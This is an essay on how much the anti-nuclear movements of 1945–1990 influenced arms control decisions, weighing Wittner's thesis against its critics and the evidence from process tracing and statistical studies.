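# How much anti-nuclear movements shaped arms control decisions

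## What were the anti-nuclear movements, and what is disputed about their influence?

The anti-nuclear movements were campaigns by scientists, churches, pacifists, trade unions and ordinary citizens against nuclear weapons. They began soon after the atomic bombing of Hiroshima in August 1945 and were largest in the early 1980s. Campaigns against nuclear power stations overlapped with them but had a different target. Some campaigners wanted disarmament, the removal of the weapons. Many asked for less, such as an end to test explosions or the cancellation of one missile. Arms control means limits on weapons, their testing or their deployment, whether several governments agree on them or one adopts them alone. The nuclear powers accepted many such limits between 1958 and 1992, but historians and former officials still disagree about how much protest contributed.

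### Three waves of protest

In *How Disarmament Activists Saved the World from Nuclear War* (2013), the American historian Lawrence Wittner counts three major waves of anti-nuclear activism since 1945, each larger than the one before.

Scientists led much of the first wave. Many had helped to build the bomb, and the sociologist David Meyer points out in *How to Save the World* that this let them see earlier than others where it might lead. They founded the Federation of American Scientists, lobbied politicians and lectured to any willing audience. Pacifists, survivors of the bombings in Japan and supporters of world government campaigned alongside them. The wave lasted only a few years, until people came to fear the Soviet Union more than nuclear war.

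Hydrogen bombs set off the second wave of protest. The United States exploded one at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific in March 1954, and over the following years protest against testing spread through much of the world. Albert Einstein and the philosopher Bertrand Russell issued a joint warning in 1955, and in 1957 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met at Pugwash, Nova Scotia, for the first of a long series of conferences. American activists formed the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE) the same year. In Britain, the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) held marches between London and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston that drew as many as 150,000 people. Women Strike for Peace in the United States, Gensuikyo in Japan and the Struggle Against Atomic Death in West Germany were also active in this period. The movement declined after 1963 because activists were tired,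 many believed the worst danger had passed, and the Vietnam War drew others away.

The third wave, from about 1979 to 1987, had two centres. In Europe the issue was intermediate-range missiles, known as the Euromissiles. The Soviet Union began deploying one of them, the mobile SS-20, in 1977. NATO responded in December 1979 with the dual-track decision, a plan to station American Pershing II and cruise missiles in Western Europe from the autumn of 1983 unless talks with Moscow produced limits first. The historian Noel Cary's *Helmut Schmidt, Euromissiles, and the Peace Movement* (2019) describes the public argument that followed, which was long because opponents had nearly four years before the missiles were due. CND revived, the Interchurch Peace Council in the Netherlands and the new Green Party in West Germany grew quickly, and a network called European Nuclear Disarmament opposed the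 missiles of both sides.

The American movement centred on the nuclear freeze. Peace groups in the United States had been asking for a temporary halt, without a treaty, to American weapons production alone. In December 1979 the defence researcher Randall Forsberg told them that most Americans would support them if they asked the same of both superpowers. In April 1980 Forsberg published a proposal that the United States and the Soviet Union together stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. By the autumn of 1982 the freeze was on the ballot in ten states, and it won in nine. Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, reports average support of 72 percent in five polls taken during 1983.

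The anti-nuclear movements drew enormous crowds, though their exact size is unknown. On 12 June 1982 marchers filled Central Park in New York for what was then the largest political demonstration in American history. Public radio station WNYC (2015) puts the crowd at "as many as one million", while *Disarmament Rally* (1982), a report that month in the student newspaper The Michigan Daily, gave 500,000 to 1 million. For London on 22 October 1983, TIME's *A peace movement peacefully masses against missiles* gave upwards of 200,000, while Kate Hudson (2023), in *A remarkable triumph for popular protest*, gives CND's own figure of 400,000. TIME also reported 700,000 in four West German cities that day, and Cary puts the national total that autumn at more than a million. A week after the London protest, an estimated 500,000 marched in The Hague, in a country of some 14 million, according to The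 Christian Science Monitor's *News In Brief*. Wittner's worldwide estimate for that autumn is five million.

Counts of the state legislatures that endorsed the freeze also differ. Wittner reports that "one or both houses of 23 state legislatures" had backed it by November 1983, while David Cortright's *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (2022) gives 17 state legislatures. The lower count probably leaves out states where only one chamber voted for the freeze, or comes from an earlier date.

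The third wave failed to achieve its immediate goals despite its size. The West German parliament approved the missiles in November 1983, and the first ones arrived within days. The US House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution, the Senate rejected a similar one, and Ronald Reagan, who opposed the freeze, won re-election in 1984. In 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated the Euromissiles. The argument about influence has lasted so long in large part because this wave was defeated first and then got something close to what it wanted.

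### The decisions in dispute

| Date | Decision | What governments did | State of the movements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958–61 | Test moratorium | The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing without a treaty; the Soviet Union resumed in autumn 1961 | Second wave growing |
| 1963 | Partial Test Ban Treaty | The same three banned tests in the air, in space and under water, but not underground | Late in the second wave |
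| 1972 | Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and SALT I | The superpowers limited missile defences and capped launchers for long-range missiles | Little mass protest against nuclear weapons |
| 1979 | SALT II | They set further limits on long-range weapons; the US Senate never ratified them | Third wave just beginning |
| 1987 | INF Treaty | They eliminated ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | Four years after the peak |
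| 1991 | START I | They cut their long-range arsenals | Movements shrinking |
| 1992 | End of US testing | Congress suspended underground tests for nine months and required an end to them by late 1996 | Movements much smaller, with allies in Congress |

Wittner sees a correlation between peaks of protest and bursts of arms control, but the dates only partly support this. The testing moratorium and the Partial Test Ban Treaty fit well. The agreements of the 1970s fit less well because they came when protest was low. Meyer notes that a campaign against missile defences did precede the ABM Treaty, but it was small compared with the movements of 1960 or 1983. The INF Treaty also fits less well because it came four years after the 1983 peak, and by then the Soviet Union had a very different leader, Mikhail Gorbachev.

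### Wittner's thesis and its critics

Wittner has made stronger and weaker versions of the claim. *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement on the Administration*, an extract from the 2003 volume of Wittner's trilogy *The Struggle Against the Bomb*, makes the strongest, that nuclear arms control and disarmament measures "have resulted primarily from the efforts of a worldwide citizens' campaign". The one-volume summary of the trilogy, as quoted in Bone's *Peace Through Protest?* (2014), makes a weaker claim, that leaving the movement out of the story makes as much sense as explaining the end of racial segregation without the civil rights movement. One can easily accept the weaker claim while rejecting the stronger one.

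Wittner argues that officials watched the movements closely and commissioned surveys of public opinion, which alarmed them. In his account, they fought back with their own publicity campaigns and, when those failed, compromised, first in their rhetoric and later in their policies. As further evidence, he notes that after the movements shrank in the 1990s, the US Senate rejected a comprehensive test ban and President George W. Bush withdrew from the ABM Treaty. He also applies the argument to countries such as Sweden and Switzerland, which considered building a bomb and decided against it.

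*Confronting the Bomb* (Wittner, 2009) draws on unusually broad evidence. The publisher's description lists the files of peace organisations, formerly top secret government records, memoirs, and interviews with activists and officials. Wittner also took part in the movement, which gives him an obvious reason to want to find that it was effective. According to *An Intellectual Activist*, a review of his memoir in New Politics, his first demonstration was a picket outside the White House in autumn 1961 against the resumption of American nuclear tests, and he later sat on the board of the disarmament group Peace Action. But Wittner says he began the research believing that the campaigns had been "ineffectual", and changed his mind in the archives. The reviewer admires the work but thinks it overstates the movement's successes at some points.

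In 2009 the Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, invited two people who had worked inside government to respond to Wittner. The Wilson Center's *Confronting the Bomb* summarises what they said. David Patterson, a historian who had edited the State Department's published records of foreign policy, broadly agreed with Wittner, but thought that most top leaders were fairly pragmatic about nuclear weapons and that the movement was one of several important influences on them. Stan Riveles, a retired arms control negotiator, recalled responding to the movement every day, but did not recognise Wittner's picture of "beleaguered, apprehensive officials". In his account, governments had wide freedom of action and tried to influence public opinion just as the activists did.

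Riveles's example was the zero option, Reagan's offer of November 1981 to cancel the planned American missiles if the Soviet Union removed all of its own intermediate-range missiles. Riveles said the administration expected Moscow to refuse and made the offer to win public support for deployment. He saw this as officials managing the public. Wittner gave nearly the same account of events but concluded that protest had pushed officials into a promise they could not take back when Gorbachev accepted it.

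James Goodby, an American ambassador, raised a different objection at the launch of the 2003 volume. According to the Wilson Center's *Book Launch--Toward Nuclear Abolition*, he thought Wittner had neglected career diplomats and too often treated presidents as if they arrived in office without opinions. In Goodby's account, Reagan already hated nuclear weapons and had opposed earlier treaties because they did not go far enough. At the same event, Wittner said that activism had its unexpected successes when it joined with sympathetic people in power, such as Gorbachev. If the campaign needed such allies, it is harder to call it the primary cause. Wittner answers this by describing Gorbachev as a "movement convert", so his argument depends largely on whether that description is right.

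Newer archival work has not settled the dispute. Cortright, who ran SANE during the freeze years, welcomes Henry Maar's *Freeze!* (2022) as confirmation that citizens shifted American policy toward arms control. Stephanie Freeman's *Dreams for a Decade* credits both activists and leaders. Vivek Thangam, in a favourable review for Air University Press, says its evidence ranges from solid to circumstantial. The historian Luke Griffith (2025) thinks the book exaggerates activists' influence, arguing that Reagan rejected the freeze, deployed the missiles, and then traded them away for strategic reasons. On West Germany, Becker-Schaum, Gassert and colleagues, in *The Nuclear Crisis, NATO's Double-Track Decision, and the Peace Movement*, report "very different and opposing perspectives" on whether Western firmness or the peace movement did more to end the Cold War. In the movement's favour, they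 add that the West German government, despite having won in 1983, judged another public fight, over modernising short-range missiles, to be infeasible.

Several explanations compete with the view that protest shaped arms control. Realists, who explain what states do by power, security and rivalry, argue that the superpowers signed agreements that suited them strategically. A technological explanation is that governments gave up tests and weapons once they had substitutes for them or could check that the other side was complying. A third explanation is that Western military strength and resolve forced Soviet concessions. Others emphasize the convictions of particular leaders, above all Reagan and Gorbachev. None of these explanations strictly rules out the others or the influence of protest, so the serious disagreement is about how much each factor mattered.

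### What "shaped" can mean

Some of the disagreement also comes from using one word for four different effects.

Protest may lead a government to take up a question it would otherwise have left alone. Political scientists call this agenda-setting, and it does not determine what the government then decides. According to Wittner, President Eisenhower's administration had no interest in arms control when it took office in 1953, but within a few years it was debating a test ban.

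Protest may also change a negotiating position. If Reagan's officials chose the zero option partly to calm European protesters, then the protests affected the American offer, even though the officials hoped the Soviets would refuse it.

Protesters also delayed new American tests by some months, though they did not prevent them. Adrian Fisher, deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency under President Kennedy, later recalled that public pressure, including pickets outside the White House, had put the tests off until April 1962. Wittner, who had stood on one of those picket lines, found this account years later in an oral history.

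The last claim, that protest caused the final agreement, is the hardest to establish. It requires a judgement about what would have happened without the protest, such as no INF Treaty or a much weaker one. Patterson, Riveles and Goodby all accept that officials had to take the movements into account, but they doubt this last claim. Evidence that a president worried about demonstrators is not enough to establish it.

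None of the four means that a movement got what it asked for. Meyer observes that even the most influential campaigns generally got much less than they demanded, and that governments could satisfy the public while the arms race continued. After the Partial Test Ban Treaty, the number of nuclear tests rose because testing moved underground.

Wittner also claims that popular revulsion helped stop governments from using nuclear weapons in war after 1945. The best evidence concerns wars against countries that could not retaliate in kind. Richard Nixon, for instance, wrote that using the bomb in Vietnam would have caused a "domestic and international uproar" damaging to American foreign policy everywhere. The claim may well be true, but it is a separate question from arms control. Historians can look for evidence of protest's influence in a treaty's date, text and negotiating record, but non-use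 continued for decades under many governments. Fear of retaliation, military doubts about the weapon's usefulness and moral horror are all competing explanations for it.

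## How can anyone tell whether protest changed a policy?

The claim that protest caused a treaty depends on a judgement about what would have happened without the protest. Nobody can observe that alternative, so every verdict on the anti-nuclear movements rests on indirect evidence, and some kinds are much better than others.

### Why attribution is hard

Protest and policy often respond to the same events. The hydrogen bomb test at Bikini in March 1954 frightened the public and gave governments their own reasons to worry about fallout. If a test ban follows demonstrations, the demonstrations may have caused the ban, or fear of fallout may have caused both. Meyer points to disagreement among experts and officials as another possible common cause. Mass movements tend to grow during such disagreements because the side that is losing inside government turns to the public for help. Where that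 happened, some people in government already wanted restraint, and they might eventually have won the argument without any marches.

Policy can also cause protest. In *Nuclear Weapons, Protest, and American Political Parties, 1944-2020*, Heaney (2024) tested both directions, using the platforms that the two main American parties adopt before presidential elections. Platforms were more supportive of arms control when The New York Times had published more articles about anti-nuclear protest in the year before the election. But protest coverage was also higher in the year after the Republicans had adopted a more pro-nuclear platform. Heaney treats both results as associations and does not claim to know how much protest and policy influenced each other. The results also call for caution because his search terms would have included protests against nuclear power stations.

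Long delays between protest and policy change make influence even harder to judge. The freeze campaign looks like a defeat if the history ends in 1984, but something like a victory if it ends in 1991. Meyer suggests asking whether activists made a policy harder for governments to maintain, instead of looking for a single decisive protest. This is sensible, but if the delay can be any length, almost every protest comes before some agreement, and the claim that protest influenced policy becomes very hard to refute.

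It is also unclear what should count as success, because movements are coalitions whose members want different things. Some opponents of missile defences in the late 1960s wanted to preserve deterrence, while others hoped to end the arms race. The ABM Treaty gave the supporters of deterrence most of what they wanted but did not end the arms race. Judging movements by their boldest demands is too strict, since nearly all would fail, and counting any step in the right direction is too lenient, since nearly all would succeed. It is better to compare the outcome with what the government had planned. Meyer observes that the United States built fewer B-1 bombers and MX missiles than planners had proposed, and built them more slowly, partly because of campaigns to abolish them. Even this comparison requires separating the effects of protest from those of cost overruns and technical problems.

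Scholars also tend to study movements that were large or seem to have won. Kolb criticizes protest research in general for this in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, so he compares campaigns against nuclear power stations in 18 countries, including several where the conflict was mild. Nobody can do quite the same for nuclear arms control, because so few governments had weapons to limit. But a fair test should at least include cases where protest and agreements did not coincide, such as the first wave of protest, which won no agreement, and the 1970s, when governments reached several agreements while there was little protest.

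### When is an official's word good evidence?

Meyer thinks memoirs and interviews with powerful people, which Wittner relies on heavily, provide little evidence of protest's influence. Leaders do not like to admit that protesters influenced them, especially on national security. They prefer to take the credit themselves, and sometimes add that they succeeded despite the protests.

This is a good objection, but it mostly undermines denials. If officials would deny being pushed whether or not it happened, we learn very little from their denials. But an official who would prefer not to admit being pushed is much more likely to admit it if it is true. So Meyer's own premise gives Wittner a reason to take some admissions seriously.

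Officials are not always reluctant to admit that protest mattered, and the admission is weaker evidence when they gain something by making it. An official who had always wanted a test ban could cite public pressure to win over colleagues. A hawkish official could blame protesters for a concession that had other causes. A president could tell Congress or an ally that public opinion left no choice. Retired officials may also give protesters generous credit when a sympathetic historian interviews them.

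An official's admission that protest affected a decision is strongest when the official took part in the decision, names it, and wrote privately at the time, before knowing the outcome. Adrian Fisher's recollection about the delayed American tests meets these standards fairly well, since Fisher held a senior post, gave a specific month and claimed only a delay. But Fisher was speaking from memory, and an arms control official had little reason to be embarrassed that the public also wanted restraint. A paper written at the time by a Pentagon official who wanted to test, complaining that the pickets were delaying the tests, would be stronger evidence.

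Officials' denials that protest influenced them should carry some weight. If a historian accepts every admission and discards every denial, testimony can only support the movement's case. A denial from an official who sympathised with the protesters would be strong evidence that they had made no difference.

Meyer's complaint about memoirs and interviews applies less to secret papers that officials wrote for one another. But a historian who searches the archives for mentions of protest will find them whether or not protest affected policy, because governments monitor many things that never change a decision. To judge how large a part protest played in the whole argument, the historian also has to read the papers that do not mention it.

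Meyer prefers to examine what governments did for changes that are hard to explain without protest. He proposes six places to look, and the right-hand column of the table gives a reason for caution about each.

| What to track | What to look for | Why it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Official doctrine | Shifts such as the one in the early 1980s, when the Pentagon dropped the goal of "sufficiency" and sought the ability to "prevail" in a nuclear war | Officials can soften their language and keep their war plans |
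| New weapons | Projects that governments shelve or pursue slowly | Cost and technical failure also kill weapons |
| Military spending | The total, and the money for particular nuclear programmes | Budgets respond to foreign threats and the economy |
| Arms control | Whether talks are under way, and how serious they are | Governments can hold talks mainly to quiet their critics |
| Rhetoric | Presidents who move from threats to reassurance | Words are cheap |
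| Culture | Films such as *On the Beach* (1959) and *The Day After* (1983) | A film can stir up protest as well as reflect it |

The list is useful, but as Meyer says, it contains causes of protest as well as effects. For example, the Pentagon's talk of prevailing in a nuclear war helped to alarm people. Whether a change is "hard to explain" without protest also depends on how thoroughly the analyst has looked for other explanations.

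### Process tracing, with a worked example

Process tracing is a more disciplined method. It means testing a causal claim within one case by looking for the evidence that each step in the claimed chain should have left. For example, if European protest led Washington to make an arms control offer such as the zero option, then allied governments must have felt threatened by the protests and told the Americans so, American officials must have drawn up an offer in response, and the president must have chosen it for that reason. Cables, drafts and minutes should contain evidence of these steps.

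Political scientists call some of this evidence a hoop test, which a claim must pass to remain plausible, though passing does little to prove it. For example, if protests shaped an arms control offer, officials must have known about the protests before they settled on the offer. Finding a finished version of the offer from before the protests began would seriously weaken the claim. If officials did know about the protests, the claim remains plausible, but so do other explanations, since officials also knew about much else, including Soviet missile deployments.

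A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very surprising unless the claim were true, such as minutes in which a president rejects an offer on its military merits and then accepts it to ease the pressure from demonstrators on allied governments. Such minutes would nearly settle the matter, but failing to find them would prove little, because people seldom write such things down and many archives are still closed.

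Most real evidence is not conclusive on its own, so several weaker pieces have to be combined. The method is to multiply the odds that the claim is true by how many times likelier the new evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The example that follows uses invented numbers and does not describe an actual offer.

Suppose a historian begins with odds of 3 to 7, or 30 percent, that protest was necessary for the offer. A retired official then says in an interview that protest drove the decision. The historian thinks the official would be twice as likely to say this if protest was necessary as if it wasn't, so the odds rise to 6 to 7, or 46 percent. The historian then finds a document from the time in which an adviser recommends the offer because of the protests. The historian judges this evidence five times as likely if protest was necessary, so the odds rise to 30 to 7, or 81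 percent.

This multiplication is valid only if the two pieces of evidence are independent. If the official reread the adviser's document the day before the interview and repeated it, the interview adds nothing, and the historian should multiply the original odds only by the document's factor of five. Or the official and the adviser may be the same person, who blamed protesters for everything. After hearing the interview, the historian should then expect to find such a document whether or not the claim is true. The document might be only 1.2 times as likely to exist if the claim is true as if it is false.

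| State of the evidence | Odds that protest was necessary | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 3 to 7 | 30% |
| After the interview | 6 to 7 | 46% |
| After both, if they are independent | 30 to 7 | 81% |
| After both, if the interview only repeats the document | 15 to 7 | 68% |
| After both, if one person with a fixed grievance produced them | 7.2 to 7 | 51% |

The same two pieces of evidence can therefore make the claim probable or leave it about as likely as not. This matters a lot for Cold War history, where a memoir, an interview and a later biography may all come from one person's memory.

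The conclusion also depends on the starting odds, so historians who agree about every document in the archive can still reach different conclusions. A realist might begin at 1 to 19, or 5 percent. The same evidence, taken as independent, would bring the realist only to 10 to 19, or 34 percent.

It is also hard to show that protest was necessary for an offer. An adviser's memo can show that protest was one reason for the offer, but the president might have made it anyway for other reasons. A historian should multiply the odds by five only if the memo is five times as likely to exist in a world where the offer depended on protest as in one where it didn't, which is not true of many memos.

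### What Giugni found by counting protests

Process tracing examines one decision at a time, and historians tend to choose dramatic ones. Statistical studies compare many years, including uneventful ones. *Useless Protest?* (Giugni 2007) examined the American environmental, anti-nuclear-power, and peace movements between 1975 and 1995. The peace movement included the freeze campaign, but also protests against American policy in Central America and against the Gulf War.

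Giugni tests three models of influence. In the direct-effect model, protest changes policy without outside help. In the indirect-effect model, protest first wins over politicians or the public, whose support then changes policy. In the joint-effect model, protest changes policy only when it coincides with political allies, favourable public opinion, or both. This model differs from the indirect one mainly in timing, since the support must be present at the same time as the protest, but the movement need not have created it.

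Giugni measured protest by counting the demonstrations, blockades and similar events reported in every Sunday and Monday edition of The New York Times. The yearly total for the peace movement ranged from 0 to 71. He measured political support by the Democrats' share of seats in Congress and the number of pro-peace statements from politicians in the same newspaper. For public opinion, he used the percentage of people who told pollsters that the country spent too much on defence. He used these measures to try to explain the yearly percentage change in defence's share of federal spending, one year after the protest.

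His results for the peace movement appear below. A coefficient of zero means no relationship. If the movement had succeeded in reducing defence spending, the coefficient for that outcome would be negative.

| Model | Relationship tested | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Protest and later defence spending | +0.45* |
| Indirect, through allies | Protest and later pro-peace statements | +0.45* |
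| | Pro-peace statements and later spending | +0.09 |
| | Democratic seats and later spending | −0.25 |
| Indirect, through opinion | Protest and later belief that spending is too high | +0.16 |
| | That belief and later spending | −0.33 |
| Joint | Protest combined with Democratic seats | +0.45* |
| | Protest combined with pro-peace statements | +0.32 |
| | Protest combined with public opinion | +0.35 |
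| | All three, using Democratic seats | +0.35 |
| | All three, using pro-peace statements | +0.29 |

*\* Statistically significant, but only at the lenient 10 percent level.*

Defence spending tended to rise after peace protests, the opposite of what the protesters wanted. Environmental protest combined with sympathetic politicians and public opinion was associated with a higher budget for the Environmental Protection Agency (+0.66), and protest against nuclear power combined with public opinion was associated with lower nuclear electricity production (−0.49). The evidence for the joint-effect model, in which protest influences policy in combination with political allies or public opinion, therefore comes entirely from these two movements.

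Giugni's explanation is that peace movements have the hardest task because other states limit what a government can do in foreign policy, and military policy affects what officials see as the state's core interests. This is plausible, but the study's design also makes an effect hard to find.

The positive coefficient probably reflects policy's effect on protest. Reagan's military build-up helped provoke the freeze campaign and continued for several years, so high protest in one year preceded high spending in the next. Giugni's regressions relate one factor to one outcome at a time, without controlling for the build-up or Soviet behaviour. He concedes this but argues that adding such controls would usually make the movement's influence look even smaller. Here they might do the opposite, because if the build-up raised both protest and spending, leaving it out pushes the coefficient upward and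 could hide a restraining effect. We cannot tell from these data whether spending would have grown faster without the protests.

The study also has only about twenty yearly observations, so a coefficient must reach roughly 0.4 in magnitude to be statistically significant even at the 10 percent level, and a moderate effect would usually go undetected. The coefficient for public opinion, −0.33, is in the direction the movement wanted but is not significant. Giugni also counts events rather than participants, so the Central Park march of June 1982 has no more weight than a small blockade.

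Giugni uses military spending to measure policy change. He argues that a percentage point means much the same in any year, whereas one law may transform a policy and another change almost nothing. He adds that nuclear arsenals cost a great deal, though he admits that spending is a less direct measure for the peace movement than for the other movements. Spending is a fair measure of whether protest cut the defence budget, but a poor measure of arms control, because most defence money pays for troops, conventional weapons and running costs. The INF Treaty eliminated a whole class of missiles without much effect on total spending, and a government can stop nuclear tests while spending more on everything else.

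### The same data by another method

Giugni and Yamasaki (2009), in *The Policy Impact of Social Movements*, reanalyzed the data with a different technique, qualitative comparative analysis. The researcher codes each case as yes or no on a few conditions, then uses logic to find which combinations accompany the outcome. This suits the joint-effect model because a condition may matter only in combination with others. The technique also allows for more than one route to the same result.

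The study covered 30 cases, each a period of unusually high or low protest by one of the three movements in the United States, Italy or Switzerland. For each case, it recorded whether protest was high, whether public opinion was favourable, whether the movement's likely allies were strong in parliament, and whether policy changed afterwards. It allowed a delay of two years for military policy.

High protest alone was never enough to change policy in any of the three countries, which supports the joint-effect model. Military policy changed after only one of the six peaks in protest by peace movements, in Switzerland in 1989–91, but after five of the seven quiet periods. Taken literally, this would suggest that peace protests make policy change less likely.

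The delay between protest and policy change is a more likely explanation. Giugni and Yamasaki code the American protest peak of 1981–83 as producing no change, and the quiet years 1987–89, when the INF Treaty was signed, as a time of change. If the earlier protests did contribute to the treaty, or to the later fall in spending, a two-year limit on the delay turns that contribution into evidence against their influence. It is just as possible that the protests affected neither, but this method cannot distinguish between the two possibilities.

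The results also depend on how the researchers sort the cases. Giugni and Yamasaki acknowledge that slight changes in measurement can change the answer, and they set some of the dividing lines partly to avoid contradictions. Contradictions remained when they analysed the United States by itself, and they left out the quiet periods of 1987–89 and 1992–93, which are two of the most interesting for arms control.

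The two studies share most of their data and use the same measure of military policy, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it would be if they were independent. They still give decent grounds for thinking that protest alone rarely changes budgets.

### Why Knopf found an effect

In *Domestic Sources of Preferences for Arms Cooperation*, Knopf (1998) examined when the United States was willing to enter talks with the Soviet Union on strategic arms (long-range nuclear weapons). He used a statistical analysis that considered several possible causes together, and supported it with case studies. He found that protest against nuclear weapons was a significant source of American decisions to seek talks.

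Knopf's and Giugni's findings are compatible, because a government can agree to talks and raise its military budget in the same year. The Reagan administration did both in 1981 and 1982, when it opened two sets of nuclear arms talks while defence spending climbed. Those years count against the movement if researchers measure budgets, but in its favour if they measure talks. Knopf also looked specifically at protest against nuclear weapons, whereas Giugni's count includes protests about wars and other issues.

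Giugni's own results hint at what Knopf found. The only encouraging result for the peace movement was that politicians made more pro-peace statements after protests. When Giugni replaced the protest counts with campaign donations by peace groups, or with the membership of peace organisations, these also predicted more statements but, like the protest counts, did not predict lower spending. Heaney's findings on party platforms are consistent with this. The link between protests and statements is tentative, because Giugni took both from one newspaper, whose editors may simply have been more interested in peace in some years than in others. Still, politicians seem to change what they talk about more readily than what they spend.

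Willingness to talk is a modest outcome, since talks can last for years and produce nothing, and a government may enter them expecting them to fail. Knopf's result is good evidence that protest helped set the agenda, but much weaker evidence that it caused any particular treaty.

In *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, Knopf (2018) looks back on his studies of the campaigns against nuclear testing, missile defences and the arms race. Like Wittner, he had been an activist. He took part in the freeze movement and went to graduate school curious about whether it had made any difference. He made the same distinction, concluding that whether a campaign makes a difference depends on the stage of the decision.

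Protest has the most influence at the start, when a government is deciding which issues to take up. Sometimes it creates a general demand to do something about the danger of nuclear war, which Knopf considers the main effect of the freeze movement. It can also make one proposal a priority. Eisenhower was open to arms control but preferred his own ideas, such as the "Atoms for Peace" plan. Knopf argues that protest at home and abroad made ending nuclear testing the priority instead.

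This influence largely disappears once serious negotiations begin. Knopf found that the details of Cold War agreements were fairly well insulated from outside pressure, which makes sense because protesters can demand an end to testing but can hardly bargain over inspections. So even when historians can't trace a treaty's clauses to protesters, protesters may still have helped get the talks started.

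Knopf describes several ways activists can influence policy besides public protest. They can work with members of Congress, strengthen sympathetic officials in internal arguments, or supply ideas and information that officials find persuasive. Officials who change their minds may never mention protest, so searching the archives for signs that they feared it would miss this kind of influence. Knopf also speculates that putting arms control on the agenda forces leaders to sit through briefings on nuclear weapons, and that some become more cautious as a result. That effect would be even harder to document.

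Campaigners can influence an American treaty again after negotiations end, when it goes to the Senate for approval. If they support the treaty, they can help a like-minded president win votes. But their support may matter less than the make-up of the Senate. Approval takes two-thirds of the senators voting, so a minority can block a treaty that most of the public supports. *Brakeman or booster?* (Böller, 2021) applied qualitative comparative analysis to 24 American decisions on arms control treaties between 1963 and 2021. It found that the strength of conservative sceptics in the Senate, together with other factors, contributed to the decline of arms control after the Cold War.

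## What turned nuclear danger into mass protest?

If protest has the most influence early in a decision, its timing matters. That timing is puzzling because American nuclear policy stayed fairly stable for four decades, as Meyer notes in *Peace Protest and Policy*, while protest against it surged and collapsed. British protest peaked in 1958–60 and again in 1981–83, according to *Cycles of protest in the post-war British peace movement*, and the public largely ignored the issue in between.

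The nuclear danger did not rise and fall with public concern about it. Both superpowers kept developing and deploying new nuclear weapons at a rapid pace after 1963, according to *From Activism to Apathy* (Boyer, 1984). Yet the share of Americans who named war as the country's most urgent problem fell from 64 percent in 1959 to 16 percent in 1965.

Meyer argues that splits among experts set off protest. This view fits more of the record than the obvious explanation, that frightening events do, but it does not easily explain how some of the movements began.

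### Fallout

The strongest evidence that shocks turned nuclear danger into mass protest comes from the Bikini test of 1 March 1954, code-named Bravo, which was about two and a half times as powerful as its designers had predicted. That spring's tests spread radioactive ash over 7,000 square miles of the Pacific. Japanese fishermen 85 miles from the test site fell ill, and one of them died. In Japan, a petition against hydrogen bombs had gathered more than 30 million signatures by August 1955.

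The first American hydrogen bomb test, in 1952, had also produced more radiation than expected, but no comparable protest followed, most likely because the test had no known victims. The fishermen of 1954 returned to a country where newspapers could report what had happened to them.

Fallout also kept coming. Boyer describes radioactive rain in Chicago in 1955, and strontium-90, a radioactive substance that collects in bone, in American wheat and milk in 1959. Each series of tests renewed the fear, and the obvious remedy was to stop testing. Even so, SANE did not appear until more than three years after Bravo.

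American opposition to nuclear testing weakened when tension with the Soviet Union rose, even though the risk of war was greater, and grew when tension eased. Presumably a crisis made Americans more afraid of the Soviet Union as well as of the bomb, and less willing to ask their own government for restraint.

### Talk of winnable war, and the false alarms

Several alarming events happened close together around 1980. NATO took its dual-track decision, the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, and the US Senate shelved SALT II. Then officials in the new Reagan administration began telling people that they could survive a nuclear war. Thomas K. Jones, a deputy undersecretary of defense, recommended sheltering in ditches covered with doors and dirt, and said everyone would make it if there were "enough shovels to go around". *Remember! it's Only a Movie!* (Overpeck, 2012) describes this as an attempt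 to calm the public.

Civil defence advice had backfired before. During the Berlin crisis of 1961, President Kennedy urged Americans to prepare for nuclear attack, and panicky requests for information flooded in. In 1980, the historian E. P. Thompson answered the British government's booklet *Protect and Survive* with a famous reply, "Protest and Survive", in which he argued that general nuclear war was "not only possible but probable" (quoted in Solomon, 2023, *Time for a Transnational Uprising Against a Reckless Escalation*).

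It is hard to say how many people agreed. Powell (2023), in *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, averaged national polls by year and found that the share who thought nuclear war likely or inevitable peaked at about 40 percent in 1982. This average is rough because it combines questions about the next few years with questions about the indefinite future. Overpeck cites a poll from late 1981 in which three-quarters of Americans expected nuclear war within a few years, but that figure looks like an outlier.

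The public also learned of false alarms in the American warning system. On 9 November 1979, computers at the North American air defence headquarters falsely showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from a training exercise had got into the live system. In June 1980 a faulty computer chip twice produced false reports of incoming missiles, and bomber crews started their engines. Newspapers soon reported the failures, and two senators published an investigation that October.

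No wave of marches followed the false alarms. They probably mattered more as an argument, since even someone who completely distrusted Moscow could worry that a faulty computer chip might start a war. But the American movement was already growing for other reasons. Voters in western Massachusetts approved a nuclear freeze in 59 of 62 towns in November 1980, on the day Reagan won the presidency. His officials' later talk of surviving a nuclear war therefore cannot have started the freeze campaign, though it surely helped the campaign recruit.

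### Near-misses, public and secret

Anti-nuclear protest shrank after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, even though it was probably the closest the superpowers came to nuclear war and the public knew about it as it happened. This makes the crisis the hardest case to explain for anyone who thinks fear produces protest.

*The Cuban Missile Crisis and U.S. Public Opinion* (Smith 2003) draws on interviews with 547 people in two Illinois communities between 27 October and 4 November. In the previous week, 65 percent had thought about the atomic bomb or fallout, up from 28 percent that spring. But 45 percent said the Cuban situation had made war with the Soviet Union less likely, while 28 percent said it had made war more likely. Only 4 percent had done anything for their own safety or survival.

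Some of these interviews took place after the two governments reached a settlement on 28 October, so relief must explain part of the result. Two towns in Illinois are also a poor sample of the country. But national polls gave similar results. In April 1963 only 5 percent of Americans expected a world war within a year, the lowest figure of the 1950s and 1960s. Most people saw the crisis as an American victory, and Kennedy's approval rating rose from 61 percent to about 75 percent.

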